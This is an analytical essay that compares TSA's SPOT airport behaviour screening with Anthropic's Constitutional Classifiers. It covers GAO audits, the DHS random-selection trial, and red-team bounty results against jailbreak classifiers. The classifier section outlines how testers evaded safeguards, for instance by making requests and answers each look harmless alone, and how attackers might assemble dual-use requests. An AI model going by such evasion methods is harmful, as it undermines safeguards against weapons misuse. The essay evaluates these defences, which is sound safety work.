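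The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), of which TSA is part, objected that most of this research concerned low-stakes lies told in laboratories, whereas SPOT officers were looking for stress and fear as well as deception in people who might be about to carry out a suicide attack. The objection is reasonable, since a student who lies for an experiment has little to fear. DHS also cited a 2008 National Research Council report, which found fairly good evidence that behaviour can reveal simple emotions. But GAO pointed out that the same report found only weak evidence that it can reveal deception, and none that it can reveal terrorist intent.

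GAO found one study, with a small sample, that had tested a similar programme at an airport in another country. Passengers whom officers picked out by behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questions from airport security. The two groups also looked different, so the researchers ran a second phase in which they matched the comparison passengers on physical attributes. The difference in further questioning disappeared, and they concluded that the first result "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

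DHS also complained that GAO had left out research on what people say, which is more promising than research on how they behave. Several studies from 2012 and 2013 suggest that interviewers can catch liars by asking questions the liars haven't prepared for. GAO replied that SPOT officers held their casual conversations only after referring the passenger, and that the passenger didn't have to answer. Evidence for a structured interview therefore doesn't support picking people out of a queue. Research on very brief facial expressions has much the same limitation, because coding them from video frame by frame takes hours.

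### Smugglers as stand-ins for terrorists

Studying real offenders is one way around the limits of laboratory research. Supporters of behaviour detection counted the arrests that resulted from SPOT referrals as successes. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, examined such claims for the Defense Department. Its report, *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008), rejects them because catching a drug smuggler or someone with an outstanding warrant is not equivalent to catching a covert combatant.

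Keller-McNulty and colleagues consulted media reports that police had arrested 1–2% of the passengers whom SPOT officers selected for secondary screening. The charges included drug possession and weapons violations, but not terrorism. The researchers asked whether police would have gotten a different result by screening random pedestrians in an American city. They had no access to data that could answer this, and DHS did not publish a trial comparing SPOT with random selection until 2011.

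The lack of terrorists to count was one problem. Another was that nobody had defined success beforehand, so any offence found after a referral could count in the method's favour. JASON also saw no evidence that a stronger signal meant a worse offence. Someone carrying a little cannabis might be terrified, while a trained attacker who believes in the mission might be calm. If the least professional people stand out most, the method could even reduce the chance of catching the most dangerous ones by keeping officers busy with the others.

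A likelihood ratio measured on smugglers applies to terrorists only if the two groups behave alike in a queue, and no one had tested whether they do.

JASON prefers to start with laboratory experiments, which other researchers would repeat and publish in peer-reviewed journals. A method would have to work both in the laboratory and in the field before anyone relied on it. The people judging the results should not know which group each subject belongs to. Laboratory studies are "necessary, but not sufficient", because a signal that is clear in a quiet room may be lost in a crowd.

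The group suggested two field trials. To test a method of detecting deceit, officers at an international airport could randomly assign travellers to the new method or the usual customs check, then compare how many smugglers each one caught. Smugglers are a fair test because they have lied on a customs form, and the method is supposed to detect lies. To test a passive sensor for hostile intent, researchers could hide it in convenience stores. The United States had about 40,000 convenience store robberies a year, which would be enough to measure a detection rate. A robber is only a stand-in for a terrorist, though a closer one than a man with an old warrant.

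The group's advice on scoring a screening system is less convincing. It recommended looking for a high negative predicted proportion, the share of unflagged people who are harmless, but almost any system scores well on this when the threat is very rare. If one passenger in a million is dangerous, a system that never flags anyone scores 99.9999%.

### The 178 sources behind TSA's revised list

After the 2013 audit, TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and gathered evidence for the ones it kept. In 2017, GAO checked all 178 sources that TSA cited. GAO counted a source as valid evidence only if it presented original research that met generally accepted standards and applied to the particular sign TSA had cited it for.

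Only three sources passed GAO's review. GAO set aside 137 because they were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 only discussed other people's research. That left 20 pieces of original research, of which 5 fell short of accepted standards and 12 didn't apply to the signs they were cited for. The remaining three supported 8 of the 36 signs, in most cases with a single source each, and TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28.

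Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program* quotes GAO's full report on several questionable TSA citations. TSA had cited four news articles about the same 2005 suicide bombing at an Israeli bus station as support for two signs, and a 2004 newsletter from a New Hampshire police training body as support for 11 signs. Of its 63 sources for heavy sweating, one met research standards, but it didn't apply to TSA's intended use.

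DHS answered that TSA can't reasonably ignore some common-sense signs, with or without valid evidence, such as unusual exposed wires or electrical switches on a person. DHS is right that wires need no study, because hardly any harmless passengers have them sticking out of their clothes, so the likelihood ratio must be high. But as GAO replied, the list also included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. Only a study can establish how often harmless passengers show signs like these.

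DHS also cited a 2013 report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said that behavioural indicators had unrealised potential. GAO replied that RAND meant a much broader set of indicators, including people's online activity and the movements of their phones, and that officers at an airport could not use RAND's indicators in real time.

Wandr.me's *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS* quotes another part of the exchange, in which DHS described how behaviour detection had caught a passenger trying to hide illegal drugs. DHS argued that terrorists might hide explosives in the same way, and GAO answered with JASON's objection from nine years earlier. DHS gave no example of behaviour detection stopping a threat to aviation.

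GAO reviewed TSA's evidence but did not test the signs themselves, so some of the 28 may work. However, TSA had a strong incentive to find good studies and had been looking since the 2013 audit. In September 2017, GAO reported that TSA still had no data on the programme's overall effectiveness.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, where one strategy works for most questions on a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps and someone without training would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them.

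*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list allows high-school chemistry, for instance, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model writes large numbers of example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

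Anthropic first invited 405 people to try to break a prototype classifier, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None contained a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A system that refuses so much should be hard to break, so the test is little evidence of whether a usable classifier could resist jailbreaks as well.

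Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. In their model, making a weapon takes several steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, which was the best tester's success rate. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed help with all of them is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could also try again or find some answers in a library.

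For the second test, Anthropic built a version of its classifiers that needed less computing power, permitted a longer list of topics, and focused on chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports an automated test in which 86% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The model blocked 14% by itself, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

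To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers ran the system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise wasn't statistically significant, so it could have been chance, but a sample of this size can't rule out a real increase. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, as expected from a classifier for chemical weapons.

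If the whole rise consisted of harmless conversations, the system's likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.0038, or about 250. The ratio for human observers is 1.2, though the comparison is rough. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a flag from this system would be right about one time in 41, and a flag from the average observer in the deception studies about one time in 8,500.

Until then, the improved version had been tested only with automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of it by trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Automated tests can only contain attacks that somebody has already thought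 of, or variations on them, which is probably why the system's 95% success rate in those tests did not predict how it would perform against determined people.

### The two-stage successor

The first classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless alone. The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a single "exchange" classifier that reads both together. This made attacks harder but took 50% more compute, so the researchers added a check that runs before it and needs much less compute.

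This first check is a linear probe. At each token, it multiplies the model's internal activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results, which gives a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one alarming word in a harmless answer doesn't trigger it. In a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges scored high enough to go to the second stage, where a retrained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave its own score. The system then combined the two:

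$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested how far the two stages overlap. They found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe uses the main model's activations, whereas both ordinary classifiers use the text, so its evidence is partly different. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more test attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first only sorts by topic, for example by checking whether a conversation is about biology.

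The table gives the results for four designs. The testers again had eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
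|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities after more than 1,700 hours of testing, but the counts are very small. If it were as weak as the design in the row above, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. If it were as weak as the oldest design, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't, because one tester may submit thousands of variations on an idea. The evidence that the final design saves computation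 is much stronger than the evidence that it improves security.

The rate per thousand attempts is also easy to misread as an attacker's chance of success. The one vulnerability in the final design took 30 hours to find, but the same attack could then work repeatedly until Anthropic noticed and fixed the vulnerability.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote without identifying the experts. They separately thank the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

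Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks that had worked against the older design. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker may therefore receive worse advice, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's performance less.

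The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the classifiers scored real exchanges without blocking them. The test needed a month of traffic because, at that rate, 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals. Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the flag rate, the share of all queries refused. The discrepancy matters little in practice because the two rates are nearly equal for a threat this rare.

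Anthropic also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is more misleading. The 2025 figure it uses for comparison is a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, measured on a small sample for a system with a different constitution. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and ran it on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of it. The drop from that rate is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These rates don't apply to newer models such as Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers cover more subjects and which has its own fallback rates.

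### What test attacks leave unknown

Anthropic has much stronger evidence that its system detects misuse than TSA had for SPOT. Anthropic tested the system it planned to use by having people with a financial incentive try to beat it, and it published the system's failures as well as its successes. TSA put SPOT into dozens of airports before anyone had tested whether the behavioral signs it relied on worked, and existing research suggested they didn't.

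A classifier's task is also easier, because it assesses the request itself instead of inferring a plan from someone's behaviour. The gap between 250 and 1.2 reflects this as well as any difference in screening quality.

JASON's objection to stand-ins also applies to red-teaming. Most participants were security researchers and enthusiasts trying to win a prize, and they differ from real attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic points out that its public demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying to make the weapon. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

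Sharma and colleagues note that testers in the first programme got paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. A state or a well-funded group might keep looking for months. Many of the programme's best-scoring reports scored well more because of weaknesses in the automated grading than because the classifiers had failed, and the researchers believe these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. Finding a vulnerability in these tests therefore does not show that an attacker could get real help with a weapon.

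The testers tried to disguise questions that Anthropic had already judged forbidden, but real misuse may not look like a jailbreak. A patient attacker might never ask a forbidden question and instead assemble a plan from dual-use requests that a pharmacologist could also have made. A test that scores answers to eight fixed questions cannot measure how often a classifier would catch such an attacker.

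Test attacks cannot show how often people try to misuse a model, because the testers decide how many attacks there are. The shadow deployment used real traffic, but it counted only the exchanges that the classifiers would have refused. Any real attack that got past the classifiers that December would be among the 99.95% of exchanges that the system passed as harmless.

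## The airport trial that compared behaviour screening with random selection

The closest thing to a field trial of behavioural screening is a DHS study of SPOT, completed in April 2011, more than seven years after TSA began testing the programme. It compared passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour with passengers selected at random. According to GAO, DHS found that SPOT was 4 to 52 times more likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition of high risk. GAO judged the result inconclusive because of flaws in the design and the data. Even if the 52-fold improvement were real, nearly every flag would still be false.

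### What DHS counted as high risk

TSA ran a pilot at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but it tested only whether officers could carry out the procedures. In 2007, DHS hired a contractor to test whether SPOT worked, and TSA began rolling it out nationally the same year. The House Science Committee's hearing record, *Behavioral Science and Security* (2011), notes that critics faulted DHS for starting the rollout before knowing whether SPOT worked.

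The contractor tested the SPOT referral report, the score sheet on which officers record a passenger's signs and what happened next. A DHS official told the House Science Committee that the report suited a statistical study because it had a fixed list of signs and TSA kept the outcome of every referral. The contractor wanted to work with officers to define the signs better before the main study began, but TSA went ahead without that step.

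The Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011) defines high-risk travellers as people "knowingly and intentionally attempting to defeat the airport security process". Nobody can observe that directly, so the contractor used four substitute outcomes: an arrest, possession of a serious prohibited or illegal item, possession of a forged document (the largest class of such items), and any of the three.

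The outcomes don't fit the definition very well. Someone the police arrest for being drunk counts as high-risk even if he didn't intend to defeat security, while a terrorist who carries nothing illegal and stays calm does not.

### Fourteen signs that worked and twenty that didn't

The study had two parts. The first, the indicator study, used TSA's records of 247,630 referrals at 175 airports between January 2006 and October 2010. The contractor compared each of 41 behavioural signs with each of the four outcomes. For each pair, it calculated an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome among passengers who showed the sign divided by the odds among those who didn't. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely among passengers who showed the sign.

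DHS reported that 14 of the 41 signs had a statistically significant positive relationship with at least one outcome, and that the other 27 had no consistent relationship with any. GAO repeated the analysis on the same data and found 18 positive signs, close to DHS's count, but also 20 with a significant negative relationship to at least one outcome. Passengers who showed one of those 20 signs might, for example, be less likely than other referred passengers to be carrying something illegal, yet officers added points for it.

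Part of the difference comes from sample size. The contractor split each year's records into two random halves and analysed them separately to guard against flukes. GAO used all the records because the outcomes were so rare that halving the data hid real relationships. Chance can't explain much of what GAO found. With 41 signs and four outcomes there are 164 odds ratios, and at the usual 5% level about eight would look significant by chance, four in each direction. The two counts can overlap, however, since the same sign may be positively associated with forged documents and negatively associated with arrests.

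A likely reason that half the signs pointed the wrong way is that every passenger in the records had already been referred. The analysis therefore compared suspicious passengers only with one another, so a sign could do well only if others did badly.

Suppose officers refer 500 passengers for sweating and 500 for avoiding eye contact, and that 10 of the first group and 5 of the second are carrying drugs. The odds ratio for avoiding eye contact is about 0.5, so it looks like a sign of innocence. But if only one ordinary passenger in 1,000 carries drugs, the people who avoided eye contact were ten times as likely as ordinary passengers to be carrying them. The same problem affects the 14 positive signs, because a sign could work better than the others on the list and still be no better than picking people at random.

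GAO's result suggests that TSA set its points badly, because officers were spending time on referrals where they found less than they did on others. It doesn't prove that the 20 signs identify harmless people in the queue.

The records were also poor. The database had room for only eight behaviours and six signs of deception per passenger, although TSA trained officers to look for 94 signs in all, and it had no automatic checks for wrong or missing entries. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes officers adding up points in their heads and typically entering them at the end of the shift. By then they would often have known whether the police had arrested the passenger, which could have led them to remember an arrested passenger as having looked more nervous. GAO had warned in May 2010 that the data were too unreliable for this kind of analysis. It gives the same warning about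 its own rerun of the analysis, which it did only to check DHS's work.

### The comparison with random selection

The second part, the comparison study, could in principle answer the question that the first could not. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports referred 23,265 passengers under the normal SPOT procedures and 71,589 at random. To choose the random group, officers were supposed to wait until a set time and select the first passenger to cross a marker at the queue entrance. That passenger and any companions went through the same referral screening, whatever their score.

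The random group makes the trial better than a count of SPOT's successes, because it gives an estimate of how often ordinary passengers have drugs or forged papers. Dividing SPOT's rate by the random group's rate shows how much the officers' judgement adds.

The range of 4 to 52 comes from this comparison. A DHS official gave Congress a single figure in April 2011, saying that SPOT was 9 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger. TSA considered the detailed findings sensitive, and GAO left them out of its public report. The 52 probably refers to arrests, because GAO mentions in a footnote that on the other outcomes the study found SPOT only "slightly" better than random selection. (That is an odd word for a factor of 4, if the 4 is one of those outcomes.)

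If so, the ratio of 52 depends on very few arrests. At 49 airports that TSA ranked among the most likely targets of a terrorist attack, about 0.6% of SPOT referrals in fiscal years 2011 and 2012 ended in an arrest. At that rate, the SPOT group would have had about 140 arrests, and a 52-fold difference in arrest rates would mean about 8 in the random group. Four more arrests in the random group would have lowered the ratio to about 36. These counts are only estimates, but they show that a few arrests could change the ratio substantially, even if the two groups were comparable.

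### How the design could have produced the result

TSA ran the trial at airports whose local managers were willing to take part. The contractor had proposed drawing a sample from 143 SPOT airports, grouped by size, but TSA decided that this would take too much time and effort. Because the airports volunteered, the results can't be generalised to all 176 SPOT airports, and the volunteers may have had keener officers than the rest. The managers also decided which checkpoints would use random selection and when. If they preferred quiet hours, and fewer offenders travelled then, random selection would have looked worse than it was.

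More of the random group than of the SPOT group travelled in the summer. TSA started with 24 airports and added one in March 2010. By July it had too few randomly selected passengers, so it added 18 more airports. Random selections rose from about 2,500 in June to more than 20,000 in August, while SPOT referrals rose only from about 1,700 to 2,800. As a result, July, August and September accounted for 61% of the random group but only 33% of the SPOT group. If summer travellers were less likely to carry drugs or forged papers, this difference would have made SPOT look better than it was.

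GAO doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but its monthly figures can be used to calculate an upper limit. The imbalance was greatest in May, which accounted for 8.2% of the SPOT group and 2.8% of the random group. Even if every offender had flown in May, the difference in timing would have made SPOT look only 2.9 times as effective as random selection. If offenders were twice as common outside the summer months as in them, which is more plausible, the factor would be 1.2. The mix of airports could have added to this effect, since the 18 airports that joined late may have supplied much of the summer surge.

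**Some of the random selection wasn't random.** At one airport, officers called out any number they thought of, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. At another, officers chose the passengers themselves, which was a coordinator's job. Local officials had also exempted some kinds of passenger because searching them seemed unreasonable. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, and 9 of those visits came in the last two months, too late to correct much.

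Excluding the exempted passengers may have made SPOT's advantage look smaller than it was. GAO says they were potentially lower-risk, so the random group would have been riskier than the travelling public. An officer choosing passengers by eye could have biased the result either way, by picking people who looked suspicious or people who looked easy to deal with.

The same officers selected and searched both groups of passengers, so they knew who was in which group. An officer who believed in SPOT may have searched someone picked at random, for crossing a line on the floor, less carefully than someone picked for sweating. Anything the officer missed on the randomly selected passengers would have made SPOT look more effective. The contractor trained officers to treat everyone identically but admitted that it couldn't fully control this, because the officers were doing their normal SPOT work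 at the same time. A member of the outside expert panel that DHS convened to review the study suggested having some officers select passengers and others search them.

For this bias alone to produce a fourfold difference, officers would have had to miss three quarters of the illegal items in the random group that they would have found if SPOT had selected the same passengers. SPOT may therefore have some real advantage in finding drugs and forged papers.

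Passengers selected by SPOT began the search closer to an arrest than randomly selected passengers did. The police had to come to the checkpoint before anyone could be arrested, and the threshold for calling them was the same for both groups. But passengers selected by SPOT already had enough points for a referral when the search began, while randomly selected passengers usually had few or none.

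Suppose a referral requires four points and a call to the police requires seven. Two passengers each show new signs worth three points during the search. The one officers chose for his behaviour already had four points, so he reaches seven and meets a police officer, who may check for outstanding warrants. The one chosen at random has only three points and goes to his gate, so if both men are wanted, only the first is counted as high-risk.

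This alone could create a large difference in arrests. If one person in 100 in each group had a warrant, and the police checked 15% of the SPOT passengers but 1% of the random ones, SPOT would lead to 15 times as many warrant arrests per passenger, even though behaviour had no connection with being wanted. DHS could argue correctly that the extra arrests are a real effect of SPOT, since calling the police is part of the programme, but calling them for 15% of random passengers would have led to just as many. GAO suggests that officers could have called the police for either group only when they found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

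**Police arrested passengers in the two groups for different reasons.** Every randomly selected passenger they arrested had a forged document or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither, and were arrested for reasons that included outstanding warrants, public drunkenness, disorderly conduct and suspected illegal entry into the country. GAO takes this as further evidence that the two groups were screened differently.

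It also helps explain how the method could do so well here even though people in laboratory studies barely beat chance at spotting liars. Drunkenness and disorderly conduct are much easier to see than lies.

These objections weaken the arrest figure of 52 much more than the illegal-items figure of 4. The head start in points affects arrests directly, and GAO concluded that the arrest result "may be considerably inflated". A search should find drugs whether or not the police come, so the results for illegal items depend more on how thoroughly officers searched and on who was travelling.

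### DHS's defence

DHS did not dispute most of these facts. The study had listed several limitations, including the risk that officers would not follow the random selection rules, and had recommended further research. In its 2013 reply to GAO, DHS argued that the limitations were not serious enough to bias the results or overturn the conclusion. It did not estimate how large each bias might be, though it needed those estimates to support its argument.

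DHS also said that its panel of experts agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random screening, but GAO disagreed. The panel had few complaints about how the contractor did the work, but it had not seen the data or the final report, and several members doubted some of the conclusions. They suggested moving some of the results on individual signs to an appendix or leaving them out. The panel also warned that the findings "could be easily misinterpreted given the limited scope of the study".

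DHS and GAO disagreed most sharply about the 20 negative signs. DHS said that GAO had used different statistical techniques, which introduced errors and made its results misleading. GAO told Congress in testimony that its analysis agreed with the study's on the positive signs, and that the study had not reported the negative ones. GAO had first repeated the contractor's method exactly, and had used the full set of records only as an extra step.

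GAO's argument is more convincing, since a faulty method would be unlikely to get the positive signs nearly right and also produce spurious negative ones. DHS could have made the stronger objection that records of referred passengers can't show how a sign performs in the queue, but that would also have undermined its own 14 signs.

GAO called the study a useful first step but concluded that the data could not show whether the signs worked. In April 2011, GAO had already pointed out that DHS had not designed the study to validate behaviour detection fully. The study did not test, for example, how long an officer can watch a queue before getting tired. DHS promised that TSA would begin more rigorous tests of a revised procedure by mid-2014. GAO welcomed this but noted that TSA had supplied no documents explaining how it would run the tests.

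### What a 52-fold improvement would mean

Suppose all the objections are wrong, and SPOT finds both terrorists and people with warrants 52 times as often as random selection does. If one passenger in a million is a terrorist, 52 in every million flagged passengers will be, or about one in 19,000. At 13 minutes per referral, officers would spend more than 4,000 hours searching passengers for every terrorist they found. If SPOT were 9 times better than chance, the figure DHS gave Congress, one flagged passenger in 111,000 would be a terrorist. With the lowest figure, 4, it would be one in 250,000.

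A rate of one terrorist per million passengers is also far too high. About 650 million people a year passed through the SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, so that rate would mean 650 terrorists a year. If there were only one a year, a 52-fold improvement would give one true case in 12.5 million flags.

Precision is only half of the problem, because the same ratio shows how many terrorists SPOT would miss. The share of threats that a screen catches equals the share of passengers it flags multiplied by its improvement over chance:

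$$\text{detection rate} = \text{flag rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}}.$$

In the busiest year of the indicator study, officers made about 99,000 referrals out of 650 million passengers, a rate of about 0.015%. Selecting the same number of passengers at random would have caught about 0.015% of the terrorists who passed through SPOT's airports. Even at 52 times that rate, the best figure in the study, SPOT would have caught only about 0.8% of them. To catch half at the same ratio, officers would have had to refer about 6 million passengers a year. The ratio would probably have fallen, because they would have had to start referring people who showed weaker signs.

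Searches with low precision could still be worthwhile, since an attack costs so much more than a pat-down. TSA made this argument in a 2012 analysis of the programme's return on investment, citing the study as evidence that the officers were effective. The agency assumed an attack on the scale of September 11 every year, costing $50 billion. TSA spent about $490 million on SPOT in fiscal years 2007 to 2010, or roughly $2,000 for each referral in the indicator study.

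On those assumptions, with one attacker among 650 million passengers, each referral prevents an average of $4,000 in losses if SPOT is 52 times better than chance, about $700 if it is 9 times better, and about $300 if it is 4 times better. These estimates favour SPOT because they assume that a referral always stops the attacker and that the metal detectors and X-ray machines never would. They leave out any deterrent effect and the burden on passengers. SPOT breaks even if it is about 26 times better than chance, so on TSA's own assumptions the programme paid for itself only if something like the arrest figure was right and applied to terrorists.

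## What airport operating records show

TSA's everyday records of SPOT cover years of normal work and show what happened to the passengers whom officers picked out and how much the officers differed from one another. Unlike the 2011 trial, the records have no comparison group, so they can't show whether officers did better than chance.

### From 61,000 referrals to 365 arrests

In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, SPOT officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for questions and a search. They called the police about 8,700 times, and the police made 365 arrests. GAO compiled these figures for the 50 airports that TSA considered most at risk of a terrorist attack, except San Francisco, where a contractor manages the officers and records their hours differently. GAO had made a similar count for the programme's early years.

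| | May 2004 to August 2008, all SPOT airports | Fiscal years 2011 and 2012, 49 airports |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 151,943 | about 61,000 |
| Calls to the police | 14,104 | about 8,700 |
| Arrests | 1,083 | 365 |
| Share of referrals that led to a police call | 9% | 14% |
| Share of police calls that led to an arrest | 8% | 4% |
| Share of referrals that led to an arrest | 0.7% | 0.6% |

In the later period, officers called the police for a larger share of the people they referred, but arrests per referral hardly changed. The extra calls seem mostly to have brought police to passengers they then let go. The two periods cover different sets of airports, so this is only a rough comparison.

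The 61,000 referrals came from only 49 airports, while the 1.3 billion passengers of those two years went through all 176 SPOT airports. Dividing the passengers by the referrals gives one referral for every 21,000 passengers, which understates the rate at the 49 airports. According to GAO, the 50 airports on TSA's list handled 68% of passengers and 75% of SPOT referrals. If the 68% is a share of the same 1.3 billion, the rate at the 49 airports was about one in 14,000.

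The share of observed passengers whom officers referred is still unknown, because SPOT did not cover every checkpoint and TSA kept no count of how many people its officers had properly watched. TSA's planners assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour. The referral rates imply that officers at the 49 airports worked roughly 6 million hours on SPOT. At 450 an hour, they would have assessed about 2.8 billion passengers, three times as many as passed through. Officers worked in pairs, but even half that figure is more than the actual number of passengers. An officer may be able to assess 450 passengers an hour in a dense queue, but that rate can't be used to work out how many people officers actually watched.

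### Arrests as a substitute outcome

TSA had no terrorists to count, so it counted arrests as a substitute. Arrests are easy to record, but they are a useful measure of security only if the people police arrest at checkpoints resemble the people SPOT was meant to find.

The reasons for the 1,083 early SPOT arrests suggest that most were unrelated to terrorism. Of those arrested, 39% were in the country illegally, 19% had outstanding warrants, 15% had forged documents and 12% had suspected drugs. GAO read the police notes on arrests that the database had left unexplained, and the reasons included drunkenness, theft and domestic violence. One of the successes TSA cited was a passenger in Portland, Oregon, who had failed to appear in court on a theft charge. Forged papers and warrants could point to a terrorist, but TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of these cases.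 They also didn't know whether SPOT had ever led to a terrorist's arrest.

The White House budget office accepts substitute outcomes for programmes whose real results are hard to observe, provided the agency can show how the substitute is connected to the result. In its November 2012 plan for measuring SPOT, TSA acknowledged that it still needed to establish how "high-risk outcomes" related to actual terrorists. It had no data on this question nine years after it began testing the programme. An AI company that counted every banned account as an attack averted would be making the same substitution.

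Arrests also depend on how the police respond. At some airports none of the calls to police led to an arrest, while at one 17% did. GAO found in 2010 that police forces varied widely in how often they responded to calls. If one force always checks for warrants and another never does, SPOT will look more successful at the first force's airport even if the SPOT officers there are no better at their jobs.

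The arrest records were unreliable. TSA audited more than 108,000 referrals from March 2010 to August 2012 and found over 8,600 errors and 14,000 possible ones. Those counts exclude errors about arrests, which nobody could count without checking each airport's records by hand. GAO therefore used the total number of arrests but did not report details about them.

TSA warned managers in its plan against tracking each officer's referrals, because officers might treat the number as a target and refer more people. GAO found that officers with higher appraisal scores made more referrals. The data fit two explanations, that better officers noticed more or that supervisors were rewarding high numbers.

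TSA spent $398 million on SPOT in the two years. If three quarters of the money went to the 49 airports, in line with their share of referrals, each referral cost about $4,900 and each arrest more than $800,000. The cost per referral was more than double the roughly $2,000 of the earlier years, mainly because officers were referring fewer people. An average officer made one referral for every 100 hours of SPOT work. At 13 minutes per referral, each officer spent about one working day in two years on referral screening. Officers were supposed to spend most of their time watching, so this doesn't mean they were idle, but nearly all the money paid for observation that left no record anyone could check.

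### Differences between officers and between airports

GAO calculated referral rates per 160 hours of SPOT work, or about four weeks, for 2,199 officers. Referrals averaged 1.57 and ranged from 0 to 26. Calls to the police averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0 to 8. At least 153 officers never led a referral in the two years, and at least 76 of them had no part in any.

The extremes probably exaggerate the differences between officers. An officer who worked only 20 hours on SPOT and made three referrals would have a rate of 24, and some of the officers with no referrals may have joined late. But the average officer made about 28 referrals in the two years, so chance can't explain an officer making none while working on SPOT for most of that time.

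The airport where officers worked accounted for much more of the variation in referral rates than their personal characteristics did. Experience, appraisal scores, race, education and the other personal characteristics in the analysis together accounted for only 3%. At one airport, officers made 3.31 more referrals per 160 hours than officers in the comparison group, a gap twice the national average. Differences in passenger numbers did not fully explain this.

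An airport effect could be legitimate. Some airports may have more smugglers, and SPOT's instructions told officers to judge behaviour against what was normal for the place. But the same pattern would appear if each local team had developed its own idea of what a nervous passenger looks like. TSA officials suggested that passenger mix, airlines and police responsiveness might be responsible, though they couldn't supply data for the right period. Police responsiveness would be a worrying explanation, because a passenger's chance of a referral would then depend partly on how quickly the local police responded.

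Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the signs differently, and officials at TSA headquarters agreed that some signs were subjective. TSA sent teams to check whether airports followed procedure, including the rules on paperwork and dress, but these checks weren't designed to test whether two officers would give the same passenger the same score.

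Referral rates can't answer that question, because two officers who each refer two people a month might choose entirely different people. The obvious test is to show several officers the same video and compare their scores. TSA planned a study of this kind for 2014, about seven years after SPOT began running nationally.

### Referrals that TSA never heard about again

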